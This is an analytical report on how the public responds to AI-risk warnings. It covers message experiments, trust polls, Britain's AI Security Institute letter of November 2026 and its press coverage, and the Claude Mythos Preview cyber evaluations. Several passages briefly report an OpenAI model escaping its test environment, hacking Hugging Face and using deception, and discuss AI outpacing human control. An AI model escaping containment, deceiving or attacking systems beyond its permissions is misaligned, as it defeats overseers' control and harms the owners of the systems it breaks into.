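Campaigners want people to act, which is harder to achieve than changing what they believe. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Fifteen times, each person saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling as reasons to act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs came first, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. The lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI risks.

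Researchers call this method maximum difference scaling. It only ranks messages against each other, so it doesn't show how many people any of the six themes would get to sign a petition. It also relies on people to predict their own behaviour. The result therefore doesn't contradict the finding that catastrophe headlines raise belief in catastrophe. Someone may come to think a disaster is more likely and still care more about her job, much as Americans in 1946 understood what the atomic bomb could do and left it to the government.

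Trippenbach and colleagues also examined Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement about the risk. The Bletchley Park summit that November, the first that governments held on AI safety, had little effect on them. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the news widely covered the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Search volume is a crude measure of concern, because people can worry about something without searching for it. As a measure of attention, it is discouraging for governments, because the summit drew less public interest than the boy's death.

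People may also support a policy without accepting the warning behind it. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran dial tests in which conservative and liberal men and women registered their reactions as they followed a script about AI risk. According to its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), participants supported six measures, including government testing of AI systems, whether or not they were worried about a future catastrophe. The report names no sponsor, though it reads like advice to a campaigner for regulation. If the finding is right, an official assessment could fail to convince people of the danger without reducing their support for government action on it.

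### The same words under another name

To test whether the messenger matters, a researcher has to keep the words the same and change the name attached to them. Polls about famous people's statements usually can't do this. One example is a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which Toscano and Stone (2026) report in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*. In that survey, 60% of voters agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment", 38% agreed with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI will bring enormous gains through faster science, and 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation.

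Toscano and Stone removed the names from the statements, so their results don't show that Americans trust the Pope on AI more than they trust the industry. Respondents were judging only the words, and a call for moral discernment is easier to agree with than a claim that AI may be the best thing civilisation has ever made. If the study had shown the names to a random half of the sample, the difference between the halves would have measured the effect of the names.

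A Chinese study comes closest to testing government warnings against company warnings. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults from an online panel each looked for 40 seconds at an invented post about a risk of AI on Weibo, a social network (Zhang 2026, *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*). Each participant was randomly assigned one of 12 versions, which paired a "visible" or "invisible" risk with one of six sources: an AI, scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media, or popular science influencers. Participants rated how credible the post was and how much they feared AI, and they reported their trust in AI and in science before and after seeing it.

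The data are public, but no results have been published yet. A finding of no difference should be read with care, because a government could be noticeably more persuasive than a company and the experiment might well miss it. Each source had about 106 readers, and a comparison between two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.38 standard deviations. That is nearly eight times the effect that the 97% consensus message had on worry about climate change. Chinese respondents may also hesitate to tell an online survey that they find their government less credible than a business, so the result might not apply in countries where people criticise ministers freely.

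Brodeur and colleagues had a bigger sample but a weaker contrast between messengers. They attributed each of their texts on AI and the environment to a scientist for some readers and to a journalist for others, and this made hardly any difference. The negative text lowered people's expectations for the environment by 28 points when attributed to a scientist and by 30 when attributed to a journalist. For the positive text, the two effects were within half a point of each other. Of the many outcomes they measured, only how much people wanted a fridge with AI in it depended on the messenger, and with that many comparisons, one such difference could easily arise by chance.

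This is good evidence that people given a clear factual text pay attention mostly to its content. It is weaker evidence about official assessments, because the journalist in the experiment was reporting scientists' findings and so had their authority too. Neither messenger was selling AI, so participants had no reason to think about motives, as readers must when deciding whether to believe a government institute or the company whose product it has tested.

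The dial tests are closer to that situation. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Engagious reports that this was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. Before the second round, the firm replaced the executives with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and used deception, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had never heard of the incident. Many were horrified and stopped dismissing future dangers as scaremongering.

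The comparison is suggestive at best, because Engagious changed other parts of the script between the rounds, didn't assign people to the two versions at random, and doesn't report the number of participants or their scores. But if an event does persuade people who are unmoved by eminent names, state evaluators would have an advantage, because their work produces such events, as when AISI got a chatbot to help with making anthrax. A sceptical listener can accept a test result without relying on the evaluators' expert opinion about the risk, but still has to believe that the test took place as described.

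### Whom people say they trust

Surveys about trust are far more common than experiments that vary the messenger, and AI companies do badly in them. In a YouGov poll described in TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, 59% of Britons had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies, compared with 52% for arms manufacturers and 64% for social media companies. Views differed little between the parties' supporters, but 76% of people who never use AI had an unfavourable opinion, compared with 34% of those who use it every day. When Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025, 42% thought that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did.

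AI scientists also have a worse reputation than other scientists, at least in the United States. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked national samples to rate scientists from 1 to 5. In February 2025, AI scientists scored 2.97 for trustworthiness, against 3.56 for scientists in general. Climate scientists had scored 3.62 in late 2023. The gap between AI scientists and scientists in general was less than half as wide for competence, at 3.65 against 3.91. Americans seem to think AI scientists know what they are doing, but seem much less sure of their intentions. AI scientists scored lowest, at 2.33, on whether their work has unintended consequences.

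Ratings of AI science differed less by politics than ratings of other sciences. On a combined five-point score, liberals rated climate science 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, and science in general 0.85 points higher. For AI science in 2025, the difference was only 0.28. A scientific panel on AI may therefore still be able to get a hearing from both liberals and conservatives, which the climate panel no longer can. It is harder to tell from these scores how much trust the AI panel would start with, because someone asked about "AI scientists" may picture an OpenAI employee or a university professor like Bengio, and the average covers both.

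Governments don't obviously do better. Government Technology's *Do Americans trust AI more than they trust the government?* reports a November 2025 survey of 1,501 American adults by the firm Proof Strategies, in which 31% trusted information from the US government, 37% trusted AI searches to provide reliable information, and 51% trusted local television. But "the US government" includes both the president and hurricane forecasters. Many people presumably trust one and not the other, and few are likely to have a view of CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models.

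The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stronger regulation, found that Americans who scored low on knowledge of AI were more likely than others to rely on AI companies for guidance on how the technology should develop. These people might also learn the most from an official report.

### Why trust may not predict persuasion

Experiments give little support for the idea, which these polls might suggest, that a warning from scientists would persuade more people than the same warning from a company or the government. Many people say they distrust AI, for instance, but Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) found in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* that telling Americans AI had written a message did not make it less persuasive. Readers can weigh an argument without relying on whoever made it. Distrust of the author matters most for claims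 that readers have to take on authority, including many findings about secret models.

Trust also depends on the task. More Americans told Proof Strategies that they trusted AI searches than that they trusted government information. But *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* found in behavioural experiments that people trusted disaster warnings more from the government than from AI, and more still when both sources agreed. When the two conflicted, people tended to follow the more serious warning, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it. If people respond to warnings about AI in the same way, they might take an official warning seriously despite a company's reassurances, even if they like the company. However, floods are more familiar than AI-assisted cyberattacks, and it is clearer how to prepare for them.

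A distrusted source can also be more convincing than a trusted one when it speaks against its own interests. Suppose a reader thinks a company would warn the public about 30% of dangerous models and only 3% of safe ones, because warnings frighten customers. She thinks a government institute would warn about 90% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones, because it was set up to look for danger. In her view, then, the company is 10 times as likely to warn about a dangerous model as a safe one, and the institute 3 times as likely. If she starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, a warning from the company should raise her estimate to 53%, while one from the institute should raise it to only 25%.

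She could still sensibly tell a pollster that she trusts the institute more, since she expects the company to keep quiet about most of its dangerous models. That difference in trust matters when there is no warning. If the institute tests the model and declares it safe, she should lower her estimate from 10% to about 2%, but if the company declares it safe, only to about 7%. On these assumptions, a reputation for honesty helps an official body more when it wants to reassure people than when it wants to alarm them. The figures are invented, and they would change completely for a reader who thinks companies exaggerate the dangers to make their products sound powerful. That reader would put the company's ratio near 1 and ignore the warning, which may be what the conservatives in the dial tests did.

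Calice, Newman and colleagues found in a national survey that Americans who trusted the organisations managing AI to do so responsibly were more supportive of AI. This correlation doesn't settle whether it matters who gives a warning either. Trusted organisations could be persuading people to support AI, or people who like AI could think well of everyone involved in it. People who distrust the companies probably worry about AI already, so a warning from anyone would add little to what they believe.

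A warning can also change how much people trust whoever gives it. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions of scientists' political orientations and credibility* gives its finding in its title. An institute that everyone trusted while it kept quiet might lose some of that trust with its first controversial warning. A poll taken before a report comes out may therefore be a poor guide to how people will see its writers afterwards.

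The experiments probably make messengers look less important than they are, because participants had to read whatever the researchers gave them. In the Chinese study, they couldn't leave the post for 40 seconds. Outside an experiment, someone who dislikes the government can scroll past its report, and a politician or editor can decide that it isn't worth passing on. Trust may have most of its effect at this stage, by influencing whether people see or read the report at all.

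### The experiment nobody has run

No study has yet shown people a real official assessment, attributed the same text to a company for some of them, and questioned them again months later. A simple study would need three groups. The first would read a page by AISI about what a model did in AISI's tests, the second would read the same page under the name of the company that built the model, and the third would read an official report on something unrelated, such as flood defences. All three groups would answer questions before reading, straight afterwards, and six months later.

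The names given as the warning's source would have to be accurate, because researchers who mislead participants should tell them so, and telling them before the last survey would bias their answers. One solution is to use a statement that AISI and the developer issued jointly, so that either name is accurate. The questions should be about specific risks, such as the chance of a major AI-assisted cyberattack within five years, since nearly everyone already agrees that AI is risky. Researchers could also ask at the end who wrote the page, in case people remember the warning but forget its source.

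The number of people required depends mostly on how small a difference the researchers want to be able to see:

n = 15.7 × (1 − r²) / d²

Here n is the number of people in each group who complete the last survey, d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between people's first and last answers. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A higher r reduces the number of people needed, because researchers can subtract the part of each last answer that was predictable from the first.

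The table uses realistic values from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which asked the same Americans twice, about four months apart, what impact they expected AI to have on the country. The two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.64, and 93% of the people who took the first survey also took the second. Applying both figures to a six-month gap, as the table does, is a little optimistic.

| Difference at the last survey (standard deviations) | Finishers per group, ignoring first answers | Finishers per group, using first answers | People to recruit for all three groups |
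|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 390 | 230 | 750 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 930 | 3,000 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 3,700 | 12,000 |
| 0.02 | 39,200 | 23,200 | 75,000 |

If people's estimates on a scale from 0 to 100 had a standard deviation of 25 points, a difference of 0.05 standard deviations would be 1.25 points. Weighting the answers to match the national population would raise all these numbers, by about two-thirds if the weights were like Annenberg's.

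Persuasion fades quickly, so its effects are hard to detect after six months. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), skilled human persuaders changed people's attitudes by 7.3 percentage points in conversation. When the researchers contacted the same people 5 to 10 months later, only 0.4 points remained, too little to distinguish from zero. AI persuaders changed attitudes by 12.9 points at first, and 1.9 points remained later, about 14% of the original effect. If AISI's name added 0.10 standard deviations to the page's effect on the first day and 14% of that remained, the difference would be 0.014 standard deviations, and detecting it would take more than 47,000 people in each group.

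No one is likely to pay for that. With 12,000 people, researchers could detect a lasting advantage of 0.05. If they found none, they could conclude that any lasting advantage from one reading was probably small. But officials rarely rely on one reading, and belief that smoking causes lung cancer grew over decades of repetition, so it would make sense to send each group a new page from the same source every month.

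The control group would matter more than usual because opinion can shift a lot without any experiment. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. A shift that large would hide the effect of any single page.

A more ambitious version would add a reassuring page about a model in which testers found nothing dangerous, again under both names, for a total of five groups and about 20,000 people. It would test whether people believe a company only when it warns but believe an official body whether it warns or reassures. If so, polls that only ask people whom they trust would miss most of what governments need to know.

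## What happened when Britain published its AI Security Institute's warning in November 2026?

On Sunday 29 November 2026, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of the AI Security Institute (AISI), wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks of advanced AI. The next afternoon Burnham quoted their letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, and had it published. The public came across this warning through the news rather than in an experiment. But there was no control group, and a lot else happened that week, so it is hard to tell how much the warning itself affected public opinion.

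### What the letter claims

The directors based their four-page letter on the observation that AI companies are "now using AI to build their next models", and they saw evidence that this was speeding up development (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). They also wrote that "recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI without human involvement, had come much closer in recent months.

The AI Security Institute begins its main conclusion with "We believe, though remain highly uncertain". It then warns that, if nothing changes, AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, and that the harm could be significant. The sentence gives no probability or date. It describes a trend, without any claim that an existing system has escaped control, so it is compatible with the judgement in February's international safety report that AI systems did not yet have the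 capabilities to escape control.

The directors also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, which is weaker than saying that the techniques will fail. They warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only after the acceleration had begun.

If they are right about that, a few uneventful months shouldn't reassure people much. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that such an acceleration has begun, and a 30% chance that clear public evidence would have appeared by now if it had. Seeing none should lower her first estimate only from 20% to about 15%. This also makes the warning hard to check, and a sceptic could fairly ask what would show that the directors were wrong.

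AISI has measured a related trend, the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete on its own. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the institute had found that this length was doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time was under five months, and the strongest models released since then are improving faster still. Doubling every eight months means growing about 2.8-fold a year, and doubling every five months means growing more than fivefold. But skill at cyber tasks is only indirect evidence of how well AI can build AI.

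### How the claims travelled

The first news stories appeared before the government put the letter online at 15:24. PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026) went up at 14:58, and Lynch and Corbett's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* (2026) followed at 15:20. Some journalists may have had advance copies, but their first readers couldn't check the stories against the letter. The government's page for the letter has no summary and only repeats the title.

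10 Downing Street's press release, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, mentions the letter but doesn't quote it or say that its writers were highly uncertain. Burnham read that caveat aloud to MPs, and Reuters, in The Straits Times, quoted him in full. The Associated Press story on WSOC-TV's website weakened it to "though is not certain", which expresses much less doubt. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* kept the words "highly uncertain" but applied them to the pace of progress instead of the danger.

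Other outlets dropped the hedge, even inside quotation marks. *Бернем* (2026), a Russian-language story from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, quotes the main sentence without it. On the Bangladeshi site bdnews24, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) presents a shortened version as Burnham's own words. Even if reporters are reluctant to edit quotations, a hedge can apparently be lost when someone translates or rewrites the story.

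Some smaller outlets also made the claim stronger. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK PM Andy Burnham warns AI could advance faster than humans can* (2026) says that recursive self-improvement has "sped up a lot", as if it had already begun. Polish Express' *Burnham apeluje o globalne działania dotyczące AI. Sytuacja jest alarmująca* says that Burnham's advisers think AI is close to slipping out of human control. HeadTopics' *PM Andy Burnham Lacks AI Urgency Amid Warnings of Recursive Self-Improvement Risks*, a summary of a Daily Mail article, says the directors warned that AI systems have already "advanced beyond meaningful human control". Someone who read only that summary would have learned a false claim that the official warning had carefully avoided making.

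Burnham's phrase, "tipping point", was less precise than the letter. In the press release, it meant the moment when AI can improve itself without human direction, which the world "could be approaching". In the committee room he said, "We're at the tipping point", referring to AI becoming a technology that does significant harm. Lynch and Corbett's tipping point is one that AI could soon reach, after which it does more harm than good.

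Twelve news headlines about the warning or the reaction to it, including ones from Politics.co.uk and the Azerbaijani agency, mention Burnham but not AISI. Readers who became more worried may therefore have been following a politician's cue, without noticing that the judgement came from the government's own testers.

### How people reacted

Much of the early criticism was that Burnham had been slow. Tom Ough wrote on the website UnHerd that it had taken a cyberattack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. The Daily Mail article attacked him for needing to be persuaded to put an AI minister in his Cabinet. Andrew McDonald of Politico thought Downing Street felt it had to show it had a grip on the issue.

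None of the four commentators in The Week's round-up disputed what AISI had said, but that is a small selection. There had been scepticism about such warnings inside the government. On 1 October, the AI minister said there was too much "doomerism" in Westminster, as reported in PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). The minister also wanted to avoid the opposite error, "boomerism".

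The opposition parties' positions are harder to determine. Neither wire story nor Self quotes an opposition politician. PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026) appeared four days after the hearing, and its title suggests that the parties hadn't yet settled their positions. If so, pollsters had a chance to measure opinion before any partisan gap opened.

The big AI companies had little reason to object. Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the Saturday, and Amodei had already written an essay in November calling for independent evaluators and ways to manage the pace of development. Stuart Harvey, who runs the company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should go further and make transparency a condition of operating there. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, gave the BBC a more specific prediction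 than the letter's: a very large number of hacking incidents in 2027, some perhaps involving AI worms that copy themselves. The Associated Press contrasted Burnham's stance with that of President Trump, who rejects international guardrails.

### What Burnham proposed to tell the public

Burnham asked for international agreement on four "guardrails". He wanted people to be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Governments and the public should hear about the risks, and developers should be open about what they know and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. He also wanted AI to be a force for good and to stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

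The guardrail on openness could change how official warnings reach people. AISI published this letter because Burnham asked it to, so the letter is weaker evidence than a warning that would have been published anyway. A duty to publish would solve this problem if it also covered reassuring findings and advice that embarrasses ministers. Downing Street's wording doesn't establish a duty that broad or specify who would tell the public.

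The government intends to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. That rule concerns attacks that have happened, so it wouldn't cover a test that showed a new model was dangerous. For AI, Burnham is relying on a "Manchester Compact" that he hopes the G20 countries will agree at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, though he told MPs that the world couldn't wait until then to act. AISI is due to publish proposed standards before the G20's next meeting in Miami.

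### What else happened that week

Any change in British opinion after 30 November could have several causes besides the letter.

| When | Event | What it could have changed without the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Week before the hearing | A cyberattack forces some services of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) offline | Fear of cyberattacks |
| Week before the hearing | The Bank of England warns of risks from frontier AI models | Worry about banks and savings |
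| 30 November | Burnham tells MPs that AI tools enabled the DWP attack | Belief that AI is already doing harm in Britain |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a six-week delay to the next stage of its latest model, to make it safer | Belief that the companies themselves are worried |
| Days after the hearing | The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advises people to open a second bank account in case of such attacks | The sense that AI risk is a personal matter |

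The attack on the DWP is the hardest event to separate from the letter, because Burnham spoke about both at the same hearing. The ministry pays pensions and benefits, so the attack gave many people a direct reason to care. The record on smoking and the atomic bomb suggests that people respond more to a danger they can connect with their own lives. Burnham also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no breakdown, and some of the increase could be due to organisations looking harder for signs of AI.

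Comparing Britain with Ireland could remove the effect of news about Anthropic's delay, which reached both countries, but not all of the effect of the attack, because it was on a British ministry.

### What Britons already thought

British concern about AI was high long before the letter. In an earlier YouGov poll, 75% of people were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, although only 29% were very concerned. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), published in May, reported the results of an April poll by the firm Opinium. Seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects, six in ten thought it would eliminate more jobs than it created, and one in five expected civil unrest. King's College London also noted that more people were negative than positive about AI in general, but that many were unsure or undecided.

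Worry also seems to have been growing. In July, Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* reported that people increasingly thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in September, after a week of warnings, some of them from AI companies' own staff. The same month, Ipsos (2026) reported that British anxiety about technology had reached record levels. Burnham told the committee that the growth in AI's salience since July was "unbelievable", but most of that growth happened before AISI wrote to him.

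But AI was competing with other major concerns for the public's attention. In June, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that people most often named the cost of living (88%), the NHS (78%) and the economy (70%) as important issues facing the country. When the ONS asked about AI's negative effects, 63% mentioned a greater chance of experiencing cybercrime, so the DWP attack confirmed a fear that most people already had.

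LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports that almost one in four people told Opinium in September they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could threaten humanity. Most of them had only cut back. People aren't always good at explaining their own behaviour, and a question that mentions stark warnings may prompt them to give the warnings as their reason. In October, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half the public still used AI every week. The Opinium poll also found that 69% wanted more regulation of AI and 6% wanted less, while 37% wanted to pause development of the most powerful systems and 18% wanted to stop it altogether.

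All these polls came before the letter. By 5 December, no pollster appeared to have published British answers collected after it came out.

### What the letter may have changed

The letter probably helped put AI on the political agenda that week, because Burnham could quote it and journalists could report it. At the same time, he announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Financial Times called the week a significant shift for a prime minister who had taken office focused on domestic issues.

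But much of the policy predated AISI's letter. Burnham had told the UN in September that cooperation on AI would be central to Britain's G20 presidency. The Budget had already put another £500 million towards testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of public services. In October, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described growing calls for regulation, and a UK parliamentary committee had written to ask ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Burnham also phoned the heads of two AI companies the day before the date on AISI's letter. The letter may have affected when he acted, or how strongly he spoke, more than whether he acted at all.

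The warning probably also affects what politicians can say to each other, even if voters haven't changed their minds or heard of AISI. Any MP can now quote the government's own testers on the danger of losing control of AI, and Burnham can't easily disown a sentence he read aloud in Parliament. The Daily Mail article already used the letter against him.

There is no evidence yet that the letter changed what the public believes. There is no evidence that it failed to, either.

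### What a tracker poll would have to show

A tracker poll, which puts the same question to new samples at regular intervals, could provide some evidence. It would need several readings from before 30 November, because worry was already rising. If the share of people who are very concerned about AI had been growing by one point a month, it would have risen three points between September and December even without the letter to Burnham. Only a rise beyond that could be due to the letter or the week's other events.

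Because 75% of people were already concerned, the share who are very concerned is the better measure. YouGov could also repeat its 10 September question, *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026), which asks whether human extinction caused by AI is realistic. But that would measure belief in the most extreme danger, and the sentence Burnham quoted doesn't mention extinction.

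Reuters and Ipsos used the right design in an American poll, asking the same question before and after September's warnings. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% to 39%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. But that rise could be due to chance. The September sample was 1,277 people, and if the August one was about the same size, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points. In Britain, with 29% very concerned to begin with, that share would have to rise by about four points for two polls of 2,000 people each to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

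Even a large enough rise would have to match what the letter says to be evidence that the letter caused it. If people learned from the letter, more of them should now believe that AI companies use AI to build their next models and that current safety techniques may not be good enough. If people mainly became more afraid of cybercrime, the attack is a better explanation, particularly if fear grew most among people who depend on the DWP. A pollster could also ask people who gave the warning. If the rise was mostly among Burnham's supporters, and they remembered him but not the institute, that would suggest they took their view from him.

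The same people should answer again in the spring of 2027. By then, news of the attack and of Anthropic's delay will probably have faded, unless news of further attacks has replaced it.

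## How do AI companies' own accounts compete with official ones?

Britons had been hearing about the dangers of AI from the people who build it for months before AISI's directors wrote to Burnham in November 2026. Companies usually speak first because they know about a model before anyone else and choose when to announce it. They also speak more often than governments and in several forms, some of which outsiders can check more thoroughly than others.

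A company's most visible account of its own model is the product launch. The company picks the date, the demonstrations and the comparisons with earlier models, and journalists on a deadline have little else to go on. The system card has much more detail. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, is 244 pages long, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. That is about five times the length of the UN panel's report, so most people who hear about a system card also hear about it secondhand. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people should read such documents as advertising to customers and investors. This goes too far as a rule for everything in them, since recent cards from OpenAI and Anthropic credit AISI with finding vulnerabilities, which an advertiser would normally leave out.

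Executives also write essays and testify to legislators. Companies disclose incidents, such as an OpenAI model escaping its test environment and hacking Hugging Face. An admission like that is easier to believe than a boast, but usually only the company knows what it has left out. Employees post on social media, and some resign in public. Their employers don't control what they say, and outsiders often can't check it.

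### How much of the discussion comes from industry

In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen, Howard and Nielsen found that nearly 60% of British news articles on AI were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and about six times as many as from government.

These figures date from four years before ChatGPT, when few ministers talked about AI, and industry's share may well have fallen since. Counting sources also doesn't measure how much they persuade readers, and an article about a company's product can be hostile to it.

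Legislators also hear a lot from industry. Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analysed six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Leach argues that they told senators a story about what AI is and where it is going, and used it to make some kinds of regulation look infeasible or even anti-American.

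Senators choose their own witnesses, though, so the witness list may reflect whom they already wanted to hear. Part of Leach's case also rests on the view that AI models only copy their training data. If that were true, witnesses who described powerful systems would have misled the senators. But that view is hard to reconcile with a model like Mythos Preview, which found bugs that had survived for years in heavily tested software.

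Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares two essays from the autumn of 2024, one by Sam Altman of OpenAI and one by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Altman's is about a thousand words long, while Amodei's is about ten thousand and heavily qualified, but Barkett finds the same four moves in both. Each writer denies being a prophet but makes prophecies anyway. Each presents very capable AI as the next stage of history, and acknowledges risks while keeping the overall story optimistic. Each also implies that companies like his own are needed to bring this future about, without mentioning their commercial interest in it.

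A reader who accepts this picture of the future may come to an official assessment already assuming that someone will build such systems and that the only open question is how safely. But Barkett doesn't claim to know how readers reacted. The choice of essays also matters, because both describe how well things could go, and the risks unsurprisingly come second. Amodei's November 2026 essay, which called for independent evaluators, might have given a different result.

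### The claim that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release

These studies describe what companies say when nobody can contradict them. In April 2026, a company made a striking claim about one model, and a government body tested the model within days.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it would not make the model generally available. In the system card, it attributed this decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities". Elsewhere it wrote that the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. Its Project Glasswing gave a small group of organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Apple, early access so that they could repair their own software first.

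Many specialists suspected that the claims about Mythos were marketing. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and long-standing critic of AI alarm, called the reaction "BS from self-delusion", as NewsX reported, and argued that smaller and cheaper models could probably do much the same. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, complained that AI companies had a pattern of making strong claims. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reported that cybersecurity experts agreed the model's capabilities mattered, though some doubted the most alarming claims.

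In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus quoted an unnamed friend in cybersecurity who objected that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model that nobody else could evaluate. The friend didn't doubt some of the results, but wanted to know the conditions in which the model had found security flaws and how much people had helped it.

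In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport described Mythos Preview's gain on a well-known cybersecurity benchmark as "solid incremental progress". The model scored 83.1%, against 66.6% for Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. The same scores can support the opposite view, because Mythos Preview failed about half as many tasks as Opus 4.6, 16.9% against 33.4%.

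Withholding the model was some evidence that Anthropic meant what it said, since a company that doesn't sell its best product gives up revenue. But Anthropic was also supplying the model to some of the world's largest software companies, with up to $100 million in credits. That is a good way to impress customers, so people could reasonably disagree about how much withholding the model had cost Anthropic.

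### What AISI's tests showed

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access to Claude Mythos Preview and published its results on 13 April in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. One of the two kinds of test it used was "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of data by exploiting weaknesses in a target system. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, none of which any model had completed before April 2025.

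The other kind is a simulated attack on a whole network, which requires a long chain of actions. One simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment.

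In May the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a newer version of the same model and published the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* By then it had also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | Finished "The Last Ones" | Finished "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Never | Never |
| Mythos Preview, as reported in April | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
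| Mythos Preview, newer version, as reported in May | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at "The Last Ones", chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between three and six successes about 37% of the time. The newer version's success at "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more likely, but the table doesn't show that it was exactly twice as good.

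AISI reported that the simulated networks it used to test Mythos Preview had no defenders or defensive software, and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Testers had also given the model access to the network and told it to attack. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but said it couldn't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

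### Which model were people arguing about?

The table gives sceptics some support, because GPT-5.5 did exactly as well at "The Last Ones" as the Mythos Preview of April, and GPT-5.5's release caused no catastrophe. In June the research organisation Epoch AI gathered all the public evidence it could find. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) traces part of the dispute to confusion between two versions of Mythos Preview. An early version, from partway through development, was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April was much stronger.

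Epoch AI attributes AISI's May results to the stronger version. If that is right, the official test that commentators cited in April was run on a weaker version than the one Anthropic's partners were already using, and for about a month the best independent evidence understated the capabilities of the model people were debating. AISI depends on developers for access, so it can only test the version they provide.

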